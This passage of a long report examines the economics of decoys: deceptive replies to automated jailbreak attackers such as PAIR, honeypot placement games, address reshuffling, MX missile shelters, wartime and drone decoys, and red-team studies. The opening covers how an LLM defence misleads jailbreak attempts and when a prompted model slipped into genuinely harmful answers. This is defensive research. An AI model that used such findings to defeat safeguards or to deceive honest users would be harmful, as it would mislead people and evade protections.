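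In another test, PAIR's judge was warned that the system might give cooperative-looking but useless replies, and a request had to succeed in at least two of three repetitions before PAIR reported a success. PAIR still reported 37 successes in 50 tasks, of which only two were real. When the system refused instead of misleading, the same version of PAIR reported eight successes, of which five were real. With only 50 tasks, the difference between two and five real successes could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much misleading replies help against an attacker that expects them.

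The misleading replies also have to be harmless. When Soosahabi and Namsani simply prompted a model without safety training to write them, it sometimes failed to follow the instruction and gave a genuinely harmful answer, which would give the attacker a real success.

### When checking is cheap

Soosahabi and Namsani say their model does not cover attackers who can check every attempt directly and with little effort. A program trying to steal a working key, for instance, can test each candidate by using it, so it doesn't need a judge and can easily discard any number of false keys.

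False finds do little for the company with the credential store if the intruder can test passwords freely, because a thousand fake ones add only a thousand quick logins. They become useful if the company limits login attempts, or if using a fake password sets off an alarm, as with honeywords. Fakes can also work when the searcher doesn't check them, and AI attackers have sometimes reported planted fake secrets as real.

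### The cost to honest users

A false success can mislead legitimate users. With a honey-encrypted vault, a user who mistypes the master password sees a list of plausible but wrong passwords instead of an error message. The user may notice the mistake only when several websites reject those passwords. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest showing a colour or picture computed from the master password. The owner would notice an unfamiliar one, but a thief wouldn't know which to expect.

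The problem is harder for AI systems. Misleading replies reach the same honest users as refusals would, because the same filter triggers both. If a system receives a million honest requests a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000, then 1,000 honest requests a day get a false reply. Someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. But a pharmacist who asks about dangerous drug combinations and gets a friendly, meaningless answer may waste time on it or, worse, believe it.

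Soosahabi and Namsani did not test how misleading replies affect honest users. They think the method may suit systems in which AI agents deal only with other software, and that people may still need clear refusals. A system could also wait for several suspicious requests before misleading anyone. That would protect someone flagged once by accident, but not the pharmacist, whose ordinary questions might set off the filter every day.

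## Where to place decoys and when to move them

The break-even numbers assume that the company hides its credential store at random among the decoys. The company has to lay out its network before the intruder arrives, and the intruder can study the company's methods before choosing a target. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The leader's best method is the one that works best against a follower who knows it and makes the best reply. For the company, that means drawing the store's address at random, because an intruder who knows how the draw works still can't predict the result.

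Randomising doesn't help against an intruder who knows the result, for example from a stolen list of decoys. The company has to guard that list as carefully as the store itself.

### Which machines to imitate

Real networks contain machines of different value, so the company also has to choose what each decoy should look like. Making every decoy look like a valuable target can fail. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a network has two real servers, worth 4 and 3 to an attacker, and the defender adds a honeypot that seems to be worth 5. An experienced attacker may find the honeypot too good to be true and attack the server worth 4.

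The cost of this mistake is easy to calculate in the smallest version of the game. A company has one real server, equally likely to hold data worth $1,000 or $2,000, and one honeypot. The attacker sees what both machines appear to be worth and attacks one. Without the honeypot, the attacker would gain $1,500 on average.

If the honeypot always looks like a $2,000 server, an attacker who sees a $1,000 server beside it knows that the $1,000 server is real and takes it. An attacker who sees two $2,000 servers has an even chance of picking the real one, and so also expects to gain $1,000. If the honeypot instead copies the real server's apparent value, the attacker always has to guess, and its average gain falls to $750, the lowest that any honeypot strategy can achieve.

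In a larger network, the company has to spread its decoys over several kinds of machine. Suppose it has ten database servers worth $4,000 each, ten file servers worth $3,000 each and 30 decoys, and the attacker can break into only one machine. If all 30 decoys look like database servers, attacking one brings only $1,000 on average. But every file server is real, so the attacker takes $3,000 from one of those instead. Four decoys would have made the database servers less attractive than the file servers, and the other 26 don't reduce the attacker's gain any further.

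If 19 decoys look like database servers and 11 look like file servers, the attacker expects about $1,400 per machine from either kind. In general, the total number of machines of each kind, real and fake, should be proportional to the combined value of the real ones. Here the combined values are $40,000 and $30,000, and the totals are 29 and 21. Machines worth less than $1,400 need no decoys, because the attacker has no reason to choose them.

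Píbil and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed the best strategies for a network of five real servers, with values from 1 to 4, and up to five honeypots. Their attacker knows only how common each value is among real servers, so the defender can also gain by randomising. A defender who made every honeypot look as valuable as possible gained almost nothing from any honeypot after the first, but under the best strategy the attacker's gain kept falling as the defender added honeypots. The best mix of honeypot values very rarely included 1 and stayed roughly the same however many honeypots there were.

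The best mix shifts towards valuable-looking honeypots if the attacker can test machines before attacking. Píbil and colleagues allowed three tests, which recognised real servers 90% of the time and honeypots 70% of the time. The mix probably shifts because the attacker can attack a valuable server with more confidence after testing it, so that server needs more protection.

Randomising can even protect a real machine that has no decoy beside it. In *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) computed honeypot placements for a television company's network. The attacker wanted to reach a studio computer and knew most of the network, but not which of several optional computers were present. One of these, adtv, was an attractive way in.

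The real network contained adtv, and the defender's best strategy with three honeypots was to add a fake copy of it three-quarters of the time. An attacker who saw two copies attacked one, accepting an even chance of hitting the honeypot, but an attacker who saw only one copy left it alone, although it was real. A single adtv had a 65% chance of being a honeypot, because defenders of networks without adtv would often have added a fake one.

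People find such strategies hard to work out. Durkota and colleagues asked 45 people, including staff of security companies, to protect a target worth 1,000 by dividing two honeypots between two kinds of computer, one four times as easy to break into as the other. About 15% of them chose something close to the optimal strategy, which would lose them 236 on average against the best possible attack. The other common approaches would lose them between 255 and 343, or 8% to 45% more.

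### When the attacker knows the disguises

A company can disguise its real machines as well as add decoys. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) models this as the Cyber Deception Game. Each machine has a true configuration, which determines its value to an attacker, and an observed configuration, which the attacker sees in a scan. The defender chooses the observed configurations, but some disguises are technically impossible, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Administrators rarely change a network, so the defender chooses one fixed set of disguises instead of randomising.

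Schlenker and colleagues consider two extreme kinds of attacker. A powerful attacker knows how the defender disguises each kind of machine, so it can work out the average value of the machines behind each appearance. A naive attacker has fixed preferences, such as always attacking Windows machines before Linux ones.

In their example, three machines are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the attacker, and each can have one of two appearances, A or B. The machine worth 10 must look like A, the machine worth 6 must look like B, and the worthless machine can look like either. If the worthless machine looks like A, the machines that look like A are worth 5 on average, so a powerful attacker chooses B and gains 6. If it looks like B, the attacker chooses A and gains 10. The defender should therefore make the worthless machine look like A.

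Against a naive attacker who always prefers B, the defender should do the opposite, which cuts the attacker's gain from 6 to 3. But if the attacker knows the disguises, the defender loses 10. A company that doesn't know whether its attackers know the disguises is safer assuming they do.

No set of disguises can push a powerful attacker's expected gain below the average value of all the machines, which is about 5.3 here. The disguises divide the machines into groups that look alike, and at least one group must have an average value equal to or above the overall average. A defender who can make every machine look the same reaches this minimum.

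This holds only if both sides value the machines in the same way. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019), in *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, dropped that assumption and found that making everything look alike can be a mistake. For example, suppose one machine is worth $10,000 to both a thief and the company. Another is worth $1,000 to the thief, but losing it would cost the company $1 million. A thief who can tell them apart takes the first. If they look the same, the thief has to guess, and the company has a 50% chance of losing $1 million.

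Schlenker and colleagues prove that when the defender can't make all the machines look alike, finding the best disguises is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof uses one of these, the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, the list 3, 2, 2, 1 can be split this way because 3 + 1 = 2 + 2.

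This list becomes a deception problem if each number is the value to an attacker of a machine that can look like either A or B. Two more machines are each worth −4 to the attacker, where 4 is half the sum of the list. One can only look like A and the other only like B. The six values add up to zero, so the attacker's expected gain can't be less than zero. It is exactly zero only if the machines that look like A have values that add up to zero, and so do those that look like B, which means the original numbers in each group add up to 4. Anyone who can find the best disguises can therefore tell whether the list splits equally.

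The result has limited practical importance because a defender doesn't need the perfect disguises for every possible network. In Schlenker and colleagues' experiments, a simple greedy algorithm found good disguises in a fraction of the time an exact solution took.

### The best share of honeypots

*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how many honeypots a network should have if attackers judge machines by how busy they look. Real machines can't change their behaviour because they have work to do, so a fixed share γ of them looks busy. The defender can make a honeypot look busy at an extra cost. The attacker knows γ and the share of honeypots, but not which machines are honeypots.

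The attacker's behaviour changes at two thresholds in the number of honeypots. Below the lower threshold, it attacks everything. Between the two, it attacks every quiet machine but only some of the busy ones. Above the upper threshold, it attacks only some of the busy machines and none of the quiet ones.

The upper threshold is the break-even rule for alarm decoys, applied separately to busy and quiet machines:

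honeypots per real machine = γ × V_b/L_b + (1 − γ) × V_q/L_q

Here V is the attacker's net gain from attacking a real machine, L is its net loss from attacking a honeypot, and b and q stand for busy and quiet. The lower threshold is the first term alone. In Xu and colleagues' example, the gain is 30 and the loss 110 for busy machines, and the gain is 10 and the loss 20 for quiet ones. If half of the real machines look busy, the upper threshold is 0.39 honeypots per real machine, or 28% of the network.

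Xu and colleagues prove that the best share of honeypots always lies at one of the two thresholds. Below the upper threshold, each added honeypot is worth more to the defender than it costs, because it draws attacks that reveal the attacker's methods. Above it, the attacker changes its behaviour, and each extra honeypot only adds to the defender's costs.

For a network in which 85% of real machines look busy, they recommend the lower threshold, 19%. But by the payoffs in their example, the defender loses 33.5 per real machine at the lower threshold and only 28.7 just above the upper one, 23%. The upper threshold is better in this example whatever share of the real machines looks busy.

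The percentages also depend on the invented losses. If the attacker lost a tenth as much by attacking a honeypot, honeypots would have to make up 79% of the first network instead of 28%.

### What a searcher gains by remembering

An automated searcher can blacklist every decoy it recognises. Once it has inspected everything, the blacklist amounts to a map of the network. The defender can make the map useless by moving the machines, for example by giving each one a new network address.

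Moving machines does little to lengthen a single search among time-cost decoys. If the company never moves anything, a searcher needs (N + 1)/2 inspections on average to find the store among N machines. If the company reshuffles all the addresses after every inspection, each inspection has a 1 in N chance of success regardless of what the searcher has already seen, so the search takes N inspections on average, which is less than twice as many. With 100 machines and inspections at a cent each, reshuffling raises the average cost of the search from about 50 cents to a dollar. For the $10,000 passwords, it lowers the break-even number from about two million decoys to about one million.

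The company can get most of this effect by reshuffling less often. If it reshuffles after every s inspections, the average length of the search is

N − (s − 1)/2

With 100 machines, reshuffling after every ten inspections gives an average of 95.5.

*DESIR* (Sun and Sun, 2016) also considers a searcher who doesn't expect the addresses to change and probes each one only once. Changing the addresses raises this searcher's average only from 0.5N probes to 0.63N, but that understates the benefit to the defender, because about 37% of such searches end without finding the server if the addresses change after every probe.

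Reshuffling matters much more when somebody reuses a map of the network. An intruder that visits an unchanging network of 100 machines ten times needs about 50 inspections on the first visit and one on each later visit, or about 60 in total. If the company reshuffles between visits, the total is about 505.

With alarm decoys, a complete map of the decoys raises the intruder's chance of success from 1% to 100%, and the intruder can sell the map to others. It can build the map by giving up one cheap account for each decoy it touches. If the company reshuffles the decoys after every alarm, the intruder learns nothing useful from being caught. Against an intruder with an unlimited supply of $200 identities, reshuffling cuts the number of decoys the company needs from 100 to 50.

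When the company gives a machine a new address, it also has to change everything else the searcher could have noted, such as the machine's name, its encryption key and the files on it. Otherwise the searcher can still recognise the machine.

### When to move

A honeynet is useless once attackers know which addresses to avoid, so people who run honeynets have studied this problem. *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) describes ways to find such sensors, and *An Attacker-Defender Game for Honeynets* (Cai, Yegneswaran and colleagues, 2009) works out how long it takes to map them.

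In their game, the honeynet occupies an unbroken block of m addresses, and the whole address space is k times as large. When the attacker probes a honeynet address, the defender can either reveal it or imitate an ordinary computer. Imitation uses up memory and other resources, so the defender can do it at most ℓ − 1 times. The attacker's best plan is to probe one address ℓ times, jump ahead by m addresses and repeat until the defender has to reveal the honeynet. It then finds the edges of the block by repeatedly halving the range in which they could lie. The average number of probes is about

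(k + 1)ℓ/2 + log₂ m

though the last term can be up to 50% larger. Cai and colleagues proved that, against a defender who imitates for as long as possible, no other plan forces the first admission sooner on average.

Suppose a honeynet occupies 1,024 of 65,536 addresses. The attacker finds it with fewer than 50 probes on average if the defender never imitates, and with about 340 if the defender can imitate nine times. The defender should move the honeynet when the imitations run out, because the attacker then needs only another 10 to 15 probes to find it.

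The honeynet is easy to map because its addresses are next to each other. If the defender scattered the 1,024 decoys at random, the attacker would have to probe nearly all 65,536 addresses to find every one.

*Camouflaging Honeynets* (Yegneswaran, Alfeld and colleagues) presents Kaleidoscope, a system that moves a honeynet once it has counted one probe for each honeynet address. It can move the honeynet for everyone or show a new layout only to the source that reached this limit. The second option leaves most honest users undisturbed, but cooperating scanners can stay below the limit by dividing the probes among themselves.

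In laboratory tests, Kaleidoscope reshuffled a network of about 130,000 addresses every few seconds. It typically delayed traffic by less than a third of a millisecond and broke no connections at normal loads. Yegneswaran and colleagues did not measure how well it protected the honeynet against attackers.

If a move does break connections, the defender has to weigh security against disruption. Clark, Sun and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense*, derive a rule for a network with one real server and n machines in total. The defender should move immediately if

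(Δ/n + βζ) × T > β

where Δ is the number of machines the attacker scans per minute, ζ is the number of new users per minute and T is the expected number of minutes until the next user disconnects. The harm from cutting off one user is β, measured as an equally bad increase in the chance that the attacker finds the server. The left side is the cost of waiting for the next user to leave, and the right side is the benefit of having one fewer user to cut off. The defender should also move whenever nobody is connected, because this disrupts no one.

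Suppose there are 100 machines, one new user connects each minute, and the next user disconnects after half a minute on average. If cutting off a user is as bad as adding one percentage point to the chance of discovery, the defender should move as soon as the attacker scans more than one machine a minute.

An attacker who knows this rule will scan just below the limit. Clark and colleagues point out that the attacker can find the limit by scanning faster and faster until the addresses change. At one machine a minute, the attacker covers the whole network in 100 minutes, unless at some point before then nobody is connected.

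Sun and Sun's system avoids most of the disruption by keeping connections open during a move. A login service gives authorised users the server's new address. However, Sun and Sun assume that the attacker is outside the users' part of the network and has no help from insiders. An intruder already inside the company's network could find the server after a move by watching where employees connect, or by using a stolen login to ask for the address.

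### Signs of bad placement

In *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks*, Zaman, Tao and colleagues (2023) study how to mix honeypots with working computers, because attackers can easily recognise and avoid honeypots that stand apart. In their model, the attacker considers machines in order of preference and has a limited number of secret attack methods. Each honeypot it attacks exposes one of these methods, and the attack ends when none are left. A honeypot protects only the machines that come after it in the attacker's order, so one the attacker would leave until last is wasted.

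A decoy that nobody touches is a warning sign, but it may only mean that nobody has attacked, so the company learns more from a known intrusion or a test by its own staff. Suppose half the machines in a large network are decoys, and an intruder opened ten real machines and no decoys. An intruder choosing at random would do this only about once in 1,000 cases, so this one could probably recognise the decoys, or they were off its route. In one experiment, an AI attacker ignored decoys beside its path. If only one machine in ten is a decoy, the same result is weak evidence, because an intruder choosing at random would miss every decoy 35% of the time.

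If only employees touch a decoy, it is probably too close to their everyday work. A fake shared folder next to the folders they use every day will mostly catch people who click on the wrong one. In the earlier example, employees touched each decoy by mistake once in ten years. A decoy that they touch once a week causes as many false alarms as 520 of those decoys. The company should move the decoy somewhere an intruder would look but employees have no reason to go, such as an administrator's folder that nobody uses any more.

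## What armed forces have learned about decoy numbers

In September 1979 President Carter chose a plan to hide 200 MX missiles, new intercontinental nuclear missiles with ten warheads each, among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Older US missiles stood in silos at known locations, and many American analysts expected that accurate Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy about 90% of them. Each MX would move secretly among its own 23 shelters. The 22 empty ones would be decoys, and a Soviet planner who couldn't tell which shelter held the missile would have to attack all 23.

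*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), a report for the US Congress, estimates how the shelters would have changed the number of warheads needed for an attack. With the missiles in silos, the Soviet Union could use 1,052 warheads to destroy most of the 2,152 on US land-based missiles. With the shelters, it would need at least 5,452 warheads to attack 3,552 US warheads, and it had only about 4,200 suitable ones. Destroying a single MX missile, which carried ten warheads, would take at least 23 Soviet warheads.

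A program that opens 23 machines one at a time, and stops when it finds the right one, needs 12 inspections on average. The Soviet Union would have needed all 23 warheads because it couldn't wait to see which shelter held the missile. Nuclear explosions destroy or deflect other warheads arriving nearby, so the attack would have had to follow a precise schedule fixed in advance. A searcher that can't stop early must inspect every candidate, so it breaks even at V/c candidates, half as many as one that can stop early.

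### How many shelters were enough

The planners assumed that 85% of Soviet warheads would work, that each working warhead would destroy the shelter it was aimed at, and that the shelters were too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. If the Soviet Union has W warheads to use against N shelters, and W is no larger than N, it destroys 0.85W shelters. With one missile for every 23 shelters, the average number of surviving missiles is

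(N − 0.85W)/23

Medalia plots the result for an attack with 2,700 warheads. When there are fewer shelters than warheads, the spare warheads hit some shelters a second time. The table shows the survivors calculated on these assumptions.

| Shelters | Missiles | Missiles that survive 2,700 warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 59 | 1 |
| 2,300 | 100 | 13 |
| 2,700 | 117 | 18 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 100 |

Building half of the planned shelter system would have saved 13 missiles instead of 100. Most of the benefit comes from shelters added once there are already more shelters than attacking warheads, so the Congressional Budget Office called the system "indivisible". For a similar reason, half the break-even number of decoys meant to use up a searcher's time is a poor purchase.

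In 1981 the Reagan administration considered a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. With 2,000 warheads, the Soviet Union could have aimed two at every shelter, and about two missiles would have survived on average.

### When the attacker builds more warheads

The table also shows how much the plan depended on the size of the attack. The 4,600 shelters would save 100 missiles from 2,700 warheads, but only about 17 from 7,000. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, estimated that without arms-control limits the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads to use against the shelters in 1990 and 12,000 in 1995. According to Medalia, the office calculated that saving 100 missiles would then take 8,250 shelters in 1990 and 12,500 in 1995, with 360 and 550 missiles. Both shelter counts follow from the formula for survivors, which can be rearranged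 as

N = 0.85W + 2,300

The United States therefore needed 0.85 of an extra shelter for every extra Soviet warhead. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) estimated that 5,500 additional shelters would cost up to $14 billion, or about $2.5 million each. (All their figures are in 1980 dollars.) At that price, the United States would spend about $2.2 million on shelters for each new Soviet warhead, plus the cost of a new missile for every 23 shelters.

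They also estimated the whole cost of a system that would leave 1,000 US warheads after an attack, for different Soviet forces.

| What the Soviet Union does | Soviet warheads | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts stricter limits on its missiles | 3,900 | $27 billion |
| Does not respond | 5,928 | $35 billion |
| Replaces smaller missiles with ten-warhead ones | 8,200 | $41 billion |
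| Builds more missiles | 9,100 | $45 billion |
| Puts more, smaller warheads on each missile | 15,000 | $48 billion |
| Builds more missiles and puts more warheads on each | 23,000 | $63 billion |

The cost of saving warheads rises more slowly than the number saved, because much of it is a fixed start-up cost. Saving 500 US warheads would cost $31 billion if the Soviet Union did not respond, while saving 2,000 would cost $41 billion.

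Critics worried most about the case in the fifth row. The Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-18, with up to ten warheads. If it split the same payload into 20 smaller warheads, each missile could attack twice as many shelters. Soule and Davison expected the Soviet Union to have 308 SS-18s, so the change would add 3,080 warheads. The United States would then need about 2,600 more shelters, which would cost around $6.6 billion, not counting any missiles to go with them.

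The attacker also knew more than the defender about whether there were enough shelters. Soviet satellites could count the shelters, and Soviet planners knew how many warheads they had. The United States could only estimate the Soviet stockpile, which might include missiles hidden in storage. Soule and Davison calculated that protection against 4,500 unexpected warheads would take 11,000 shelters instead of 5,500. GAO, Congress's audit office, warned in 1981 that nobody could yet predict the final number of shelters or the cost.

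Shelters were also slow to build, whereas a company that runs out of fake passwords can make more in an afternoon. Building 4,600 shelters first and adding more if they proved too few would have left American missiles vulnerable until the mid-1990s.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the plan might encourage the Soviet Union to build more warheads. In *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of its main report on the missile, the office explains that the United States couldn't stop building shelters until they outnumbered the Soviet warheads that threatened them. The Soviet Union, in turn, might not stop adding warheads until it saw construction end. A treaty limiting warheads would have solved the problem, but the United States would have needed it so badly that Soviet negotiators could have demanded large concessions. Supporters of the plan thought instead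 that the Soviet Union would see that it could gain nothing by adding warheads and would agree to limits.

### Keeping the locations secret

All of these counts assume that an empty shelter looks exactly like a full one. A missile in a shelter still gives off many signals, including heat, sound, radiation, traces of chemicals and a disturbance of the magnetic field. If Soviet sensors could reliably detect just one of these, the Soviet Union would need to attack only 200 shelters instead of 4,600. With two warheads for each shelter, or 400 in all, it could destroy all but four or five missiles.

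Recognizing only some of the decoys would also greatly reduce the number of surviving missiles. If the Soviet Union could identify half of the empty shelters as empty, it would have 2,400 left to attack, and 2,700 warheads would leave about 27 missiles instead of 100.

The Air Force planned to fill every empty shelter with a simulator, a 500,000-pound arch of steel and concrete that imitated the mass and other signals of the missile and its launcher. A missile would move about every six months. Whenever the transporter stopped at one shelter, it would stop at all 23, and at each it would swap one simulator for another or a simulator for the missile. An observer who saw every stop would learn nothing about where the missile was. A company that moves its credential store could do the same by replacing every machine at once.

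The decoys had to be this elaborate because the locations they hid were so valuable. The Office of Technology Assessment called keeping the locations secret "the equivalent of a new technology". A scientist from the Los Alamos laboratory told a seminar in Congress that secrecy seemed possible in the 1980s, but worried about whether it would still be possible 20 or 25 years later. The shelters would still be standing by then, and Soviet sensors would have improved.

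Critics also pointed out that the United States would never know whether the secret had held. Supporters proposed a permanent team of American experts, with access to more information than any spy, that would try to locate the missiles and correct any weakness it found. They also replied that the Soviet Union couldn't be certain it had found every missile, and would be staking its survival on that. This doubt was itself a deterrent because a mistake would bring nuclear retaliation, whereas an intruder who picks the wrong machine usually risks much less.

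Arms-control agreements created a further difficulty that companies don't face, because the United States had to prove how many missiles it had without revealing where they were. The designers therefore gave the shelters removable doors so that Soviet satellites could check that each group of 23 contained at most one missile. A large mound of earth would block the entrance to each group, and moving it would take at least a day, so nobody could quietly bring in a second missile. If the Soviet Union built a similar system, it could put extra missiles in the empty shelters, and the United States might not be able to detect them.

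On 2 October 1981 President Reagan cancelled the shelters but kept the missile, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Planning by the Air Force and Others* (1981). Medalia writes that Reagan had earlier objected to the plan's cost, complexity and effects on the region, so the decision doesn't show that the counts were wrong. There was also no obviously better choice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) found five feasible ways to protect the missile, all with serious risks, high costs or other major drawbacks.

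### Cheaper warheads and cheaper inspections

Cheaper warheads affect the number of shelters needed much as cheaper inspections affect the number of decoy machines needed, because both let the searcher check more candidates for the same money. But the price of an inspection can fall further and faster. The Soviet Union could have increased its warheads about 2.5 times, from 5,928 to about 15,000, by dividing the payloads on the same number of missiles, but this would have taken years of flight tests and production. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, an AI attacker cut its loss on each honeypot by a factor of 12 just by running a better check.

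A warhead is also used up when it explodes, whereas a program can open 4,600 machines today and another 4,600 tomorrow. The shelters were therefore useful even if they failed to protect the missiles. An attack on the silos would have left the Soviet Union with some 4,000 warheads for other targets, such as the areas around US bomber bases. Soule and Davison note that an attack on the shelters could nearly exhaust its missile force, leaving few warheads for anything else. Decoys on one company's network give much less protection to other companies, because an intruder that has inspected them can still use its program elsewhere.

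Spending a weapon on a decoy also ends that weapon's search. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, studied this for a small flying weapon that searches an area by itself and attacks the first object it accepts as a target. If it accepts a real target with probability p and a false one with probability q, and its route contains n false targets on average, then

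chance of hitting the real target = p × (1 − e^(−qn))/(qn)

In their example, there is one real target and n is 25. At the best sensor setting, the weapon correctly rejects about 97.5% of false targets and wrongly rejects 28% of real ones. It hits the real target 53.5% of the time, hits a false target 31.8% of the time, and otherwise attacks nothing. With ten times as many false targets and the same sensor, the best possible chance of hitting the real target falls to about 20%.

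For this weapon, every decoy acts as an alarm decoy, although nobody has to hear an alarm. A commander who limits the weapon's chance of attacking a false target to at most 20% has to accept that its chance of hitting the real one falls to 48.3%. Kish and colleagues also let the weapon become less strict during the flight, so that near the end it would attack almost any possible target, but this improved its chance of success by at most 3.4%.

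A computer intruder with only one login attempt can make the same mistake as the weapon. Usually, though, an intruder doesn't have to commit so early, because it can enter a machine, leave and come back.

### Decoys for missiles in space

In missile defence, the attacker uses decoys and the defender searches. A long-range missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, where it coasts for about 20 minutes. The missile can release balloons at the same time. Without air resistance, a balloon weighing less than a kilogram follows the same path as a warhead weighing hundreds of kilograms, so the defender can't tell them apart by how fast they fall.

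A defence can tell balloon decoys from warheads when they re-enter the atmosphere, because the balloons slow down much sooner. But by then a warhead from an intercontinental missile is less than a minute from the ground. Interceptors that wait until re-entry can protect only a small area around each site, so a defence of the whole United States has to choose its targets in space.

The United States has deployed only 44 interceptors to stop intercontinental missiles. If it fires four at each threatening object, as analysts often assume, it can attack 11 objects. One missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoy balloons would use up the entire supply.

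An attacker can put a warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty ones, instead of building decoys that look exactly like a bare warhead. Such decoys would have to match the warhead's shape, temperature and motion, all of which the defender may have studied for years. The balloon hides most of these features. The attacker can also make every balloon slightly different and put small heaters in the empty ones, so that no particular size or temperature identifies the one with the warhead.

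In 2000 a group of scientists led by the physicist Andrew Sessler argued that any country able to build an intercontinental missile could also build such balloons, and that they would defeat the defence the United States was planning. Critics also pointed to early tests, such as one in October 1999 in which an interceptor hit a mock warhead accompanied by a single, much larger and brighter balloon. That test showed that an interceptor could hit an object in space and choose between two that looked very different, but it gave little evidence that it could choose among objects the attacker had made to look alike.

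The argument that defences can tell warheads from decoys depends on watching them for longer with several sensors. A warhead inside a balloon adds mass, which may change how the balloon wobbles or how quickly it cools. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in 2012 that a powerful radar and the heat sensors on interceptors, watching the same objects at the same time, could find differences that either would miss alone. Firing one interceptor, observing the result and then firing another would provide more information. The committee criticised the existing US system for not doing this well and wanted the government to take the problem much more seriously.

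Much of the evidence is secret, and neither side has tested against a real opponent's decoys. The physics favours an attacker that knows which features the defender measures. However, an attacker that has rarely tested its decoy balloons in space can't be sure they will inflate properly or look as intended.

### Decoy airfields and fires

British decoys in the Second World War had to fool a person looking down from an aircraft, often at night. Early in the war, the Air Ministry built dummy airfields, some with fake aircraft for daytime and others with only rows of lamps that looked like a runway in the dark. After the German raid on Coventry in November 1940, the ministry added groups of controlled fires in open country near cities. Crews lit them after a raid had begun, so that later bombers would mistake them for the burning target.

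A common estimate is that the decoys drew about 5% of the bombs dropped on Britain. That would be a large effect for some lamps and fuel, but the figure is uncertain because night bombers often missed by miles, and some bombs that fell near a decoy would have landed in a field anyway. Investigators could count craters, but they usually couldn't tell what the crew was aiming at. Counting every nearby crater overstates the effect, while counting only those at the site leaves out bombs that were aimed at the decoy and missed.

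The timing of the decoy fires mattered as much as their number. They had to be burning before the real fires became unmistakable, and firefighters had to keep the real ones under control, because a pilot who knew the area could tell them apart if he saw both. The decoys worked because a crew had only a few minutes over the target and could drop its bombs only once. A crew that could have returned the next morning to check before dropping anything would have been much harder to fool.

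### Unarmed drones over Ukraine

Since 2024 Russia has sent large numbers of unarmed decoy drones into Ukraine alongside its Shahed-type attack drones. One of the most common decoys is the Gerbera, which is made of plywood and foam. Some decoys carry a reflector that makes them look larger on radar. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia was sending.

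Suppose a raid consists of 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and the defenders have 60 missiles that never miss. Without the decoys, the defenders could shoot down every armed drone. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, they hit about 30 armed drones, and about 20 get through.

A Gerbera decoy costs an estimated $10,000, compared with tens of thousands of dollars for an armed drone. A Patriot air-defence missile costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at a Gerbera spends roughly 400 times what the attacker did. Ukraine can't afford to do this often, and it needs its Patriots to stop ballistic missiles, which few of its other weapons can do.

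Leaving suspected decoys alone is risky, because some drones of the same type have carried cameras or small explosive charges. If, to use invented figures, one in 20 apparent decoys is armed and would do $500,000 of damage, ignoring each one costs $25,000 on average. Shooting at all of them is then worthwhile only if it costs less than $25,000 per drone. Russia therefore doesn't need to arm many decoys to make the defenders treat the rest as threats.

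Ukraine has responded mainly by making each shot cheaper. It uses mobile teams with machine guns, and in 2025 began to rely more on small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. When a single $3,000 interceptor destroys a Gerbera, Russia loses more money than Ukraine. Decoys therefore no longer drain the defenders' budget, but they can still help Russia by keeping crews and radars busy while armed drones pass.

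Ukraine also jams satellite navigation, which sends some drones off course. A jammer resembles an intruder's search program more closely than a missile does, because one transmitter can affect many drones night after night, and sending more decoys does not use it up. Russia has instead had to fit its drones with antennas that resist jamming.

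## How human attackers and scanning programs responded to decoys

The break-even formulas describe a searcher that weighs costs calmly, whereas human attackers lose patience and doubt themselves. Until AI models could break into computers, controlled experiments on network decoys mostly measured how the decoys affected people.

### One team, four visits

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an early case study with a red team, professionals whom organisations hire to attack their own networks. Four times, about six months apart, three experts tried to explore a working research network and steal content from it, thinking aloud as they worked.

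On the first visit, the team of experts didn't know about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines but received 83% of the attacks. Per machine, a decoy received about 21 times as many attacks as a real computer. The team attacked whatever looked most vulnerable, which at the time meant Windows XP. When attacks failed, they blamed their typing or their tools and didn't question the machines.

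Before the second visit, the researchers told the team of experts about the decoys. This made the team more cautious but no better at finding decoys. The team switched from Windows XP to Windows 7 machines, although both groups contained real computers and decoys.

The third time, the researchers warned the team about decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time looking for them and never concluded that the warning was false. The warning also led it to confidently label some real machines as fake, an error called a false rejection when describing filters.

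For the last visit, the team had the decoy system's user guide. The decoys were still harder to identify than the experts expected, but the team now knew what set off an alarm and could avoid it, though only by using slower, older methods. That gives a defender more time, which is useful only if someone is looking for the intruder by other means.

The same three people made all four visits, so practice may explain some of the changes. Every visit also included decoys, a warning, or both, so there was no baseline for comparison.

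### The Tularosa study

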